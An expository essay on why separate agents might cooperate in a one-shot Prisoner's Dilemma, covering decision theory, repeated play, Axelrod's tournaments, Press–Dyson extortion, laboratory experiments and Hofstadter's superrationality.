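# Cooperation without repeated play: can reasoning alike, or merging, make separate agents one?

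## The one-shot dilemma and four meanings of shared identity

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. In its best-known puzzle, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The usual solution is repeated play, because players who expect to meet again can punish a betrayal later. This solution isn't available in a one-shot game, which has no later round in which to reward or punish anyone.

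Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed other remedies for the one-shot case. The players might choose knowing that a similar reasoner will make the same choice, or read each other's decision procedure before moving. They might reason as members of a team, or hand both choices to a single agent. People often say that such players share an identity or are in some way one. This can mean several things, and two agents can count as one in some of these senses but not in others.

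### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on game theory at the RAND Corporation, tried the game on two colleagues in early 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the idea to psychologists. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), two bank robbers sit in separate cells, and each may confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the accomplice serves serious time. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a firearms charge.

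In a more everyday example from the same entry, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Best of all, for either of them, would be to have two caps. Each must decide separately whether to give their cap away or keep it. Both do better if they swap than if they both keep their caps, but each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does.

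Staying silent and giving the cap away are the cooperative moves; confessing and keeping it are defections. With numbers for how much each player wants each result, the game looks like this (the first number in each cell goes to the first player):

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

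If the second player cooperates, the first player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives her more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. It is also better when she is unsure what the second player will do. If the second player cooperates with probability *q*, she gets 3*q* on average by cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, by defecting. The difference is 1 + *q*, which is never less than 1. To follow this argument, she needs to know only her own payoffs, not whether the second player is rational.

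Equilibrium analysis leads to the same conclusion. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, the mathematician John Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy is the best available while the others' strategies stay fixed. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 3 to 5 by switching. The two lopsided outcomes aren't either, since the lone cooperator could move from 0 to 1. Only joint defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Randomising adds no others, because, as Nash observed, no equilibrium can involve a dominated strategy. One of the paper's small examples has the same structure, with payoffs of 1 each for cooperating, −1 each for defecting, and 10 against −10 when only one defects.

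Yet both players prefer joint cooperation, which gives them 3 each, to joint defection, which gives them 1 each. They also prefer it to taking turns exploiting each other, which would average 2.5 each. No arrangement could give both of them more than 3, because the payoffs in each cell of the table total at most 6.

Some critics, including the economist Ken Binmore, argue that there is no point in looking for a solution to a problem of this form, because rational players will not cooperate if cooperation is not an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma records this objection. If they are right, anyone who claims to have made one-shot cooperation rational must have changed the payoffs, the players or the rule by which they choose.

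### Causal decision theory

Dominance arguments are not always sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether the result will be a pass or a fail, and concludes that it is better not to study. But studying makes passing more likely, so the student cannot treat the result as settled when comparing the two options. Likewise, a player in the dilemma can safely rely on dominance only if her move does not influence the other player's move.

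Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act whose effects are best in expectation, and it separates good dominance arguments from bad ones. For each act, the chooser lists the ways things might stand, weights the value of the outcome in each by how probable that state would be if she performed the act, and adds up the results. The "if" concerns what the act would cause. Studying changes the student's chance of passing, so it can be the better choice. The prisoners are in separate cells, and neither move affects the other, so *q* is the same whichever act the first player considers, and the expected payoff from defecting is higher by 1 + *q*.

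The causal reading matters most when the two players resemble each other. If a coin with an unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory describes a similar case, in which the players are psychological twins who know that they think alike. If one twin cooperates, that is excellent evidence that the other does too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate. In the entry's terms, cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious". Twins who follow causal decision theory therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

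Many people find this hard to accept. Under the main rival, evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things stand, and twins who follow it cooperate. Philosophers have not settled the dispute between the two theories, which began with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor who fills a box in advance.

### What the standard analysis fixes in advance

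For Nash, a game consists of a set of players, a list of strategies for each, and a payoff function for each. All of this, including the number of players, is fixed before anyone deliberates. In the table above, one player picks a row and the other picks a column, so neither can pick a cell alone. The philosopher Susan Hurley (2003), in *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality*, objects to fixing the players in advance. She argues that judging acts by their consequences does not require the judge to be a single person. She calls what the standard analysis holds constant the unit of agency, meaning whatever asks "what should be done?", whether an individual, a group or a person at one moment.

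The analysis also assumes that each player acts only on their own payoffs. Davis (2004), in *Identity and Commitment*, sets out three assumptions that Amartya Sen distinguished and that economists often treat as one: that a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and circumstances, that her only goal is her own welfare, and that she chooses only in pursuit of her own goals. The dilemma needs only the last of these. Bill may care a good deal about Rose, and his payoffs may already reflect that. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, make the same point about altruists, who each act only on their own preferences even though those preferences take other people into account.

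Enough altruism changes the payoffs. If each player came to value the sum of the two original payoffs, joint cooperation would be worth 6 to each, cooperation by only one player 5, and joint defection 2. Cooperating would then beat defecting whatever the other player did (6 against 5 if the other cooperated, and 5 against 2 if the other defected). The game would no longer be a dilemma, but there would still be two players, each deciding what to do.

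Nash assumed that each participant "acts independently, without collaboration or communication". Independence can mean a causal condition, that neither player's move influences the other's. It can also mean a statistical condition, that a player's move carries no information about the other's, so she can hold the other's strategy fixed in thought while she varies her own. Strangers who know nothing of each other may well meet both conditions, but the psychological twins meet only the causal one. Much of the argument over one-shot cooperation concerns whether a rational player may make use of the correlation between her move and the other's.

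Repeated play changes none of this. Later rounds give the players new reasons to cooperate, but they remain two separate choosers with separate payoffs.

### Four meanings of shared identity

Davis reports that Sen distinguished "being identical" from "sharing an identity" with other members of a group. That distinction is too coarse for one-shot games, because two agents may make the same choice, have the same goals, take the standpoint of "we", or be one decision-maker.

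The psychological twins make the same choice because they reason alike, whereas any two players in a symmetric game could both cooperate by luck. Philosophers call this link a logical correlation, which is a dependence between two choices that comes from similar reasoning, without either choice causing the other. It is a limited kind of unity, since twins who both defect have it just as fully as twins who both cooperate. The twins also want different things. Each wants the 5 for herself, so "that I am paid" refers to a different person depending on which twin says it. A preference that refers to its holder in this way is an indexical preference, and even a perfect copy would express it in the same words but have a different goal.

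An example adapted from Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, illustrates shared goals. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give. If both care only about global warming, they have the same goal, and neither has any reason to wish that the other's money were its own. They may still reason differently and back different projects. In the original example, their goals overlap only partly. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, but a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each values the result at 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each values it at 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first values the result at 50,000 and the second at 20,000. The funds therefore face another Prisoner's Dilemma, even though they agree about most of what matters.

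Even a small difference in goals can prevent cooperation, as another example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for picking the lower level or 2 if they pick the same. If both pick 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, which gives the other a reason to drop below 6, and so on until both pick 0. This is the only equilibrium, and each agent gets 2. With enough quality levels, both agents still end up at the lowest one even if the bonus is arbitrarily small relative to the stakes. Even when agents have exactly the same goals, individual reasoning doesn't fully settle what each should do, a problem theorists study through a coordination game called Hi-Lo.

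The standpoint of "we" is harder to see from outside. Suppose two picnickers in a park run to the same shelter when it starts to rain, and two dancers make exactly the same movements as part of an outdoor performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* starts from a case like this, which the philosopher John Searle described with larger groups. The picnickers' separate actions happen to converge, whereas the dancers act together, and each dancer's intention to run depends on a further intention about what "we" are performing. A common aim would not be enough to make the picnickers act together. Searle also imagined business graduates who all intend to help humanity by pursuing their own interests, trusting to Adam Smith's invisible hand. They share an aim and each means to do her part, but they are not acting together.

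Gold and Sugden define this standpoint in a way that fits games. A person identifies with a group if she conceives of it as a unit of agency, acting as a single entity in pursuit of a single objective. A player who instead identifies with another person by counting that person's outcomes as her own has different payoffs, but she still asks "What should I do?" A player who identifies with the pair asks "What should we do?", may well answer "both cooperate", and then does her part. But because the standpoint is an attitude, one player can hold it when the other does not. On Searle's account, someone can intend that *we* push a stalled car while the other person is only stretching before a run. In the dilemma, a player who makes this mistake cooperates alone and gets 0.

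Being one decision-maker does not depend on the attitudes of the people whose choices are at stake. Suppose Bill and Rose give both caps to a friend and let the friend decide who wears which. The friend is now the only chooser and can pick the swap directly, choosing a cell of the payoff table rather than a row. Bill and Rose need not think alike, want the same thing or feel like partners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on shared agency has a similar, larger case. If the United States counts as an agent that set out to win the space race, then a graduate student who lived on its physics funding and cared nothing for the race was still part of that agent.

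A single person may also contain more than one decision-maker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma includes the philosopher Gregory Kavka's example of a hungry person with a health-conscious side and a taste-conscious side. The first ranks a granola bar above sherbet, then no snack, then chocolate gelato. The second ranks gelato above sherbet, then no snack, then the granola bar. If one side insists and the other gives way, the insistent side gets its favourite. If both give way, the person buys sherbet. If both insist, the person buys nothing, which both sides like less than sherbet. Each side does better by insisting, whatever the other does, so the person goes hungry. Such sides may not be real agents, but the example shows why counting people does not settle how many units of agency a game contains.

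Each of the four meanings of shared identity can apply without at least some of the others, so the claim that two agents cooperate because they are "really one" is incomplete until it is clear which meaning is intended. Which kind of shared identity does each route to one-shot cooperation (reasoning alike, reading each other's procedure, reasoning as a team, or merging) produce? And does cooperation require any of them, given that players who meet repeatedly can cooperate without a shared identity?

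## Repeated play: cooperation between players who stay separate

Two players who expect to meet again can cooperate even if they reason differently, want different things and dislike each other. Each needs only to care about her own later payoffs and believe that the other will remember what she does now. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, gives the best-known version of this account. It discusses the trenches of the First World War, where British and German units that faced each other for weeks often held their fire as long as the other side did, and shot back when it didn't. These soldiers cooperated because they expected to face the same enemy the next day, not because they shared an identity.

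A defender of this account can explain much of the talk about shared identity in the same way. People treat members of their own village or regiment better than outsiders, but those are also the people they will meet again. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) describes, and then criticises, a hypothesis that extends the account to single encounters with strangers. On this hypothesis, human ancestors mostly dealt with members of their own small groups and couldn't be sure which encounters would recur. They lost little by mistaking a single encounter for the start of a relationship, but a lot by making the opposite mistake.

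With the payoffs in the first table, one of the two errors can lose a player far more points than the other. Suppose a stranger begins by cooperating and will never forgive a defection. If they meet only once, a player who cooperates gets 3 points instead of 5. If they meet ten times, a player who defects at the start gets 14 points instead of 30. Cooperating is then the better bet whenever the chance of ten meetings is above one in nine. If people evolved to make this bet, they cooperate in one-shot games because their ancestors played repeated ones, and shared identity isn't needed to explain why they cooperate.

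### Retaliation and the chance of another round

The simplest threat is permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect in every later round. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, a formula that *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* derives for the standard model. Against an opponent who retaliates permanently, a player who always cooperates expects

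3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If she defects now, she gets 5 in this round. Her opponent never cooperates again, so the best she can do afterwards is to defect as well and get 1 each time:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

When δ is one half, the game lasts only two rounds on average, and both plans are worth 6 points. With a higher δ, she strictly prefers to cooperate. The calculation is the same in every round because the expected future is the same. The threat is also credible, because once one player has switched to permanent defection, the other can do no better than defect too, and neither gains by returning to cooperation alone.

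Tit-for-tat is milder than permanent retaliation. A player who uses it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. An opponent can therefore defect once, cooperate through one round of punishment, and return to mutual cooperation. Over the first two of those rounds she gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and then 3. The second round happens only with probability δ, so tit-for-tat deters her from defecting when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. If δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, permanent retaliation deters defection but tit-for-tat does not.

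### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a round-robin tournament of repeated dilemmas, with the same payoffs as in the first table. Fourteen programs entered, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each match lasted 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points a match, compared with the 600 that unbroken mutual cooperation would earn. The top eight programs never defected first. Axelrod then published the results and held a second tournament with random match lengths, so that nobody could plan for the last round. It drew 62 entries, many designed to improve on tit-for-tat, but tit-for-tat won again.

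Tit for tat won by doing fairly well with nearly everyone. It never outscored its opponent in a match, because it defected only in response to a defection. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defected first, it retaliated, it forgave, and opponents could easily work out what it was doing. None of these requires a program to resemble its partner or share a goal with it.

Later work supports the general idea more than it supports tit-for-tat itself. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) summarises simulations of more than 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments. Strategies that had excelled under Axelrod's conditions often failed against a wider range of opponents. The winners still tended to be nice and to reciprocate, but they were also "slightly envious" and adjusted to their surroundings.

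### Too many equilibria

Repetition can sustain outcomes other than cooperation. Under the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, any pattern of moves that gives each player a higher average payoff than she could guarantee herself can be an equilibrium when δ is high enough. In the dilemma, a player can guarantee herself 1 by always defecting, so every pattern that gives both players more than 1 on average qualifies.

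Some of these patterns are far from fair. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds the first defects while the second cooperates. The first averages 4 points a round and the second 1.5. If both threaten permanent retaliation against any departure from the pattern, the second player is most tempted in odd rounds, when she could take 5 at once. She sticks to the pattern if δ is at least about 0.84, because an average of 1.5 is better than the 1 she would get each round under retaliation. Defection in every round is also an equilibrium for any δ.

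So the threat of retaliation explains why players might keep cooperating, but not why they settle on fair cooperation in the first place. To explain that, defenders of repeated play have to add something, such as a precedent, a conversation, or a process of learning or natural selection. A critic may suspect that they sometimes need to add a shared standpoint, though the theorem does not require one.

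### Known endings and mistaken moves

Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Both defect in the tenth, because no later round remains in which to punish defection. Nothing they do in the ninth can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, leads them to defect in every earlier round. It requires both players to be rational, and each to be confident that the other is rational and expects her to be rational too, and so on through the rounds.

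David Kreps, Paul Milgrom and colleagues showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that the argument can fail when players are slightly unsure about each other. If each thinks there is a small chance that the other simply plays tit-for-tat, even a selfish player may want to appear to be a tit-for-tat player for most of a long game. She cooperates until the end is near, when her reputation is no longer worth protecting.

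Mistakes cause a different problem. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection, the first copies that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake, which may lead them into mutual defection. If both players make rare mistakes at the same rate, they eventually spend a quarter of their time in each cell of the payoff table and average 2.25 points instead of 3. Permanent retaliation does even worse, because one mistake ends cooperation for good.

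More forgiving strategies can repair some of the damage. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) simulated evolution among very simple strategies that sometimes made errors in a turn-taking version of the game. Populations settled into one of three equilibria. In one, everyone always defected, and in another, everyone retaliated permanently after a defection, so cooperation was lost in both. The third sustained cooperation through a mixture of strategies, dominated by one that punishes a defection once and then tries to cooperate again.

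Neither forgiveness nor reputation helps in a true single encounter. Only the evolutionary hypothesis about errors that do little harm still applies. It explains why people might cooperate in such a game, but it doesn't show that they are right to.

### Extortion

In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found that a player in the repeated game has a more aggressive option than retaliation, which is to force a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. The strategies that do this, which they called zero-determinant strategies, are among those that choose each move with fixed probabilities based only on the last round.

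In one of their examples, which uses the payoffs above, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after she cooperated and the other defected, 7/26 after she defected and the other cooperated, and never after mutual defection. Her average payoff then exceeds 1 by three times as much as her opponent's does. The opponent does best by always cooperating. The extortioner still defects in 4 rounds out of 11, so she averages about 3.73 and the opponent about 1.91. An opponent who never cooperates can hold the extortioner's average down to 1, but then also averages 1.

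In *How game theory calls cooperation into question* (2015), Singer reports that the manuscript intrigued the theoretical biologist Joshua Plotkin because it appeared to undermine a standard explanation of cooperation in nature. The threat to that explanation looks smaller once extortioners have to play each other, because if each player's surplus over 1 must be three times the other's, both surpluses are zero. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) summarises evolutionary findings that selection favours extortioners only in quite small populations, because they exploit each other so heavily. Generous strategies from the same mathematical family do fairly well. A player who uses one lets her partner earn more than she does until both cooperate fully.

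These replies apply to populations, where successful strategies spread and meet copies of themselves. They don't protect one person who faces one extortioner and adapts in her own interest. She cooperates in every round, so an observer who counted only her moves might think the relationship was friendly.

### Repeated dilemmas in the laboratory

Experiments confirm that the prospect of later rounds increases cooperation. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Pedro Dal Bó (2005) compared games of exactly one, two or four rounds with games of the same average lengths that continued after each round with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the games with random endings, players cooperated in about a tenth of their choices when there was no chance of a second round, and in more than a third when the chance of continuing was 3/4. They also cooperated more than players in games of the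 same average length with a known ending.

But a chance of another round above the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had students play a long series of repeated games with changing partners. Mutual defection paid 25, a lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator 12. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48. By the formula above, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation at those payoffs if the chance of another round is at least 0.72, 0.40 or 0.08 respectively. The actual chance was 1/2 or 3/4. When it was below the threshold, cooperation dwindled as the students gained experience. With a payoff of 32 and a chance of 3/4, just above the threshold, cooperation remained a minority choice. With a payoff of 48 and the same chance, most students came to cooperate.

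The difference makes sense if players are unsure how a new partner will start. Suppose each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects, then defects from then on. When mutual cooperation earns each player 32 points a round and δ is 3/4, the cooperative plan earns 3 points more than always defecting over the whole game if the partner has the same plan, and 13 points less if the partner always defects. A player should choose it only if she is at least 81 per cent confident that her partner will too. When mutual cooperation earns 48, the gain is 67 points and the loss is still 13, so 16 per cent confidence is enough.

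Players who know which round is last don't behave as backward induction predicts, at least at first. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had participants play 25 games of ten rounds each. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then defected. Over the series, they began to defect earlier, as if they were learning the backward argument one step at a time.

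To learn why people choose their moves, some experimenters have replaced each player with a team of two who must agree on a choice, and recorded the discussion. In *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games* (2016), John Kagel and Peter McGee did this with games whose last round was known in advance. Teams at first cooperated less than individuals, but soon cooperated more. Teammates wrote to each other about the higher payoffs from cooperation and the likelihood that the other team had noticed them too. They fully expected the other side to defect near the end, and usually planned to defect only about one round earlier than in the previous game.

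In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, David Cooper and Kagel (2023) studied games with no known last round. Teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals and kept it up more steadily. Cooperation spread mainly because some teams cooperated first, hoping their opponents would follow. The teams' discussions also showed that they improvised, and that their plans differed from the strategies a standard statistical method inferred from their moves. Teams that cooperated with each other talked about incentives and the other side's likely reaction, which is good evidence for the defender of repeated play. The two members of each team had to decide jointly, but the opposing teams stayed separate.

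### Does repetition explain human cooperation?

An equilibrium may exist without evolution ever reaching it or staying there. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators behave exactly like everyone else, so they can multiply by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can spread by exploiting them. The title of *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* refers to this kind of instability.

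Efferson and colleagues found a more serious weakness when players can choose how much to cooperate. In their model, two players each start with an endowment of 1. The first can pass any part of it to the second, who then passes back any part of her own endowment, and each transfer is doubled. If both pass on everything, each ends up with 2. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for answering the partner's latest one. Escalating players give back more than they received, where possible, and de-escalating players give back less. "Ambiguous" players answer low transfers with higher ones and high transfers with lower ones, so pairs that include them tend to move towards intermediate levels of cooperation.

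The researchers simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 members each, under 936 combinations of conditions, with 50 runs of each. Repetition often produced lasting cooperation when they excluded ambiguous strategies, but cooperation appeared and then collapsed when those strategies were allowed. Escalating players spread first. Since they all open with large transfers, they have little room to escalate further, and stronger and weaker forms of escalation do almost equally well. The population drifts until ambiguous players can invade, and de-escalating players then replace them. Raising the number of interactions per pair from 100 to 1,000 made little or no difference.

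Competition between groups did not reliably help on its own either. It produced cooperation within groups only if few members migrated, the richer group nearly always won, and migration came before the game, so that members couldn't carry their gains away before the groups competed. But repetition within groups and competition between them often produced far more cooperation together than the sum of their separate effects, because repetition made cooperation possible and competition kept it from gradually disappearing.

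The same researchers then ran a one-shot version of the game with members of two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. The groups lived about 30 kilometres apart and had no memory of hostilities. Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for informal labour, and played with someone from her own group or from the other. Second movers stated in advance how they would respond to every possible transfer from zero to five kina.

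First movers gave more to members of their own group than to outsiders, with about six times the odds of a higher transfer. Second movers escalated with their own group and de-escalated with the other group. Only the model that combined repetition with group competition regularly predicted this pattern. Either mechanism alone usually predicted low transfers and de-escalation with everyone.

The experiment tests present behaviour, and applying its results to ancestral conditions depends on the models. Repetition has produced more cooperation in other models. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024), populations that relied on direct reciprocity mostly defected when the chance of another round was 0.5, but mostly cooperated when it was 0.99. The simulations in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) produced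 almost complete cooperation across a broad range of mutation rates, provided that populations were large and selection was fairly strong. Efferson and colleagues cited earlier work on the two-move dilemma in which cooperation rates rarely exceeded one half, even under the most favourable conditions. The dispute is therefore partly about which strategies and rates of change are realistic.

The Papua New Guinea results also don't show why the players gave. A person may give generously to her own group because she cares about its members, because she expects them to reciprocate, or because she thinks of the group as "we", and the transfers would look the same in each case. In a laboratory study, *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, competition sharply raised contributions within groups even though the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round. The explanation there was that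 competition had aligned individual and group interests, which is a change in incentives.

### Players who recognise each other

The physicists Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel have proposed an evolutionary route to cooperation that involves no explicit arrangement to reciprocate. In the usual model without reciprocity, each individual has the same probability of cooperating with everyone. Morozov told Nautilus, in *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), that such populations collapse into defection within about 500 generations. The payoffs were 10 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 20 for the defector and −10 for the cooperator. In the new model, the probability depends on who the opponent is, so an individual may cooperate with her own type and a second type but cheat a third.

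Morozov and Feigel (2026) report in *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* that opponent-specific responses are enough to produce high levels of cooperation without assuming kinship, spatial structure or explicit reciprocity. Players must recognise opponents consistently over multiple encounters, so the result does not show that strangers who meet once will cooperate. In *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, an announcement from the Hebrew University, Steigman (2026) describes two populations simulated over 2,000 generations. One reached nearly complete cooperation and stayed there, while the other collapsed into selfishness.

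According to Morozov in Nautilus, cooperation is less secure over longer periods. A type that many others treat well multiplies quickly and takes over. Most encounters are then between members of that type, so the society collapses if they cheat each other. If they cooperate, it remains stable until a new mutant outcompetes them and the cycle begins again.

Strategies can also evolve to recognize each other by their moves. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, compared 164 strategies for the repeated dilemma and trained others by simulated evolution. The best at resisting invaders used a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which a strategy can identify its own copies. This is the closest that repeated play comes to shared identity, but it isn't very close, because two players who learn that they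 follow the same rule still make their own moves and collect their own payoffs.

### Can a list of moves describe a change of players?

Critics can object that these models could not test whether shared identity matters, because in nearly all of them a fixed set of players choose whether, or how much, to cooperate. Hurley's complaint about fixing the unit of agency in advance applies to repeated games as much as to single-round ones. When Bill and Rose hand both caps to a friend, no sequence of "give" and "keep" can describe what they do, because afterwards neither of them is choosing.

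Defenders reply that the modeller can write down a larger game. Researchers have already added a move for leaving a partner who defects, as in the experiment in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (2016). Theorists have also built games in which players can merge and split. Suppose the friend takes over for Bill and Rose only if both agree. With the payoffs in the first table, each gets 3 if both agree. Otherwise they play the original dilemma and get 1 each. Neither can lose by agreeing, so two separate and selfish players have a good reason to put a single agent in charge.

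This is a strong reply, but it makes the results depend on what the modeller adds. Efferson and colleagues gave players one more dimension of strategy, and lasting cooperation disappeared. The larger game also needs its own list of players at the start, and somebody has to specify whose interests the friend will serve.

Other changes do not look like added moves. *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty, 2026) drops the usual assumption that individuals revise their strategies independently, and considers temporary coalitions that can revise their members' strategies together. The options are still "cooperate" and "defect". This is easy to model mathematically, but as a rule about who decides rather than as an added move. It is even harder to use added moves to represent a player who begins to ask "What should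 we do?", because she has the same two options as before and has done nothing that her partner could see or respond to.

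## Superrationality: similar reasoners choose alike

If the psychological twins described earlier are sure to think alike, they will never make different moves, which rules out two of the four cells in the payoff table. A twin who notices this might compare only the remaining two. She gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so she cooperates.

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard 1988) traces this symmetry argument to Anatol Rapoport, who later submitted tit-for-tat to Axelrod's tournaments. Rapoport proposed it in a 1966 book without pressing it strongly, and later supported a different solution. The philosopher Lawrence Davis discussed it in 1977. The best-known version is by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), which reprints two columns he wrote for Scientific American in 1983. He called players who reason this way superrational.

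### The argument, premise by premise

Hofstadter's version has six steps:

1. All the players face the same problem, with the same moves, payoffs and information.
2. Each decides by reasoning alone, and a valid argument compels everyone who understands it.
3. Each player knows this about the others, knows that they know it about her, and so on.
4. Therefore either all the players will cooperate or all of them will defect.
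5. Each player gets more if all cooperate than if all defect.
6. Therefore each should cooperate.

To support the second step, Hofstadter imagines two schoolchildren in distant counties who each divide 507 by 13 and get 39, though neither has influenced the other. If the dilemma also has a right answer, competent reasoners should reach it independently. The third step separates superrational players from merely rational ones. A player who saw the symmetry but thought her opponent had missed it would have no reason to expect their choices to match.

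In any symmetric game, superrational players choose the strategy that gives each of them the highest payoff, assuming everyone uses it. This is an alternative to Nash's definition of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by switching strategy alone, whereas in a superrational equilibrium, the players can't do better by all switching to another strategy together. Mutual cooperation is therefore the superrational equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, even though the Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

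The strategy may involve chance. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, each expects

3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*².

This expected payoff rises to 3 at *p* = 1, so certain cooperation is best. If the temptation were bigger, with a lone defector getting 10 instead of 5, each player would expect 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*², which peaks at about 3.67 when *p* is 2/3. Superrational players would then defect with probability 1/3.

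In another of Hofstadter's examples, the Platonia Dilemma, the players need to randomise. A trillionaire offers a billion dollars to one of twenty reasoners, who cannot contact each other. A player wins by being the only one to send a telegram. If all twenty make the same definite choice, nobody wins, because either everyone sends a telegram or no one does. The best common strategy is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send only if one particular face comes up. The chance that exactly one person sends is then about 38 per cent, which gives each player a little under a 2 per cent chance of winning. A player whose roll goes against her will want to send anyway. Hofstadter replies that someone who would ignore the die never really decided to abide by it.

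### Twenty friends and a lottery

Hofstadter also wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C or D. That choice would count as the friend's move against each of the other nineteen, with the payoffs of the first table in real dollars. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He told them to consult nobody and to aim only to make as much money as possible for themselves.

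He expected most of them to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. One defector, Sidney Nagel, had lost sleep trying to justify cooperating, but decided that he might as well treat everyone else's move as fixed. Axelrod also defected, because he saw no reason to cooperate without later rounds. Three of the cooperators gave reasons other than the superrational argument. Chris Morgan followed a coin flip, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 gained by cooperating than $10 gained by defecting.

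Scott Buresh came close to superrational reasoning. He assumed that everyone was thinking the same things he was, and he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he inferred that six or seven people would cooperate. He worked out that he would make about three times as much by defecting, and defected. He had used his own thoughts as evidence of other people's, a habit psychologists call social projection, but he didn't treat his final decision as evidence of what they would decide.

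These counts are weak evidence about whether the argument is sound. The players were all friends of one man, who later wished the letter had stressed that everyone was to rely on reason alone. But the result does show how easily the third step can fail, since a player who accepted the whole argument and cooperated would have been wrong about fourteen of the other players.

The first column ended with a contest open to anyone, the Luring Lottery. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and a single postcard could claim any number of entries. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. On that guess, each should have rolled an imaginary 6,667-sided die and entered once only if a chosen number came up, which would have made the average prize nearly $520,000. He received more than 2,000 postcards and letters. Of these, 1,133 asked for one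 entry and 33 for a million. Nine asked for a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) and fourteen for a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros), which left the prize worth nothing. Many who asked for a single entry thought they were cooperating. Hofstadter disagreed, and those entries alone would have cut the prize to about $880.

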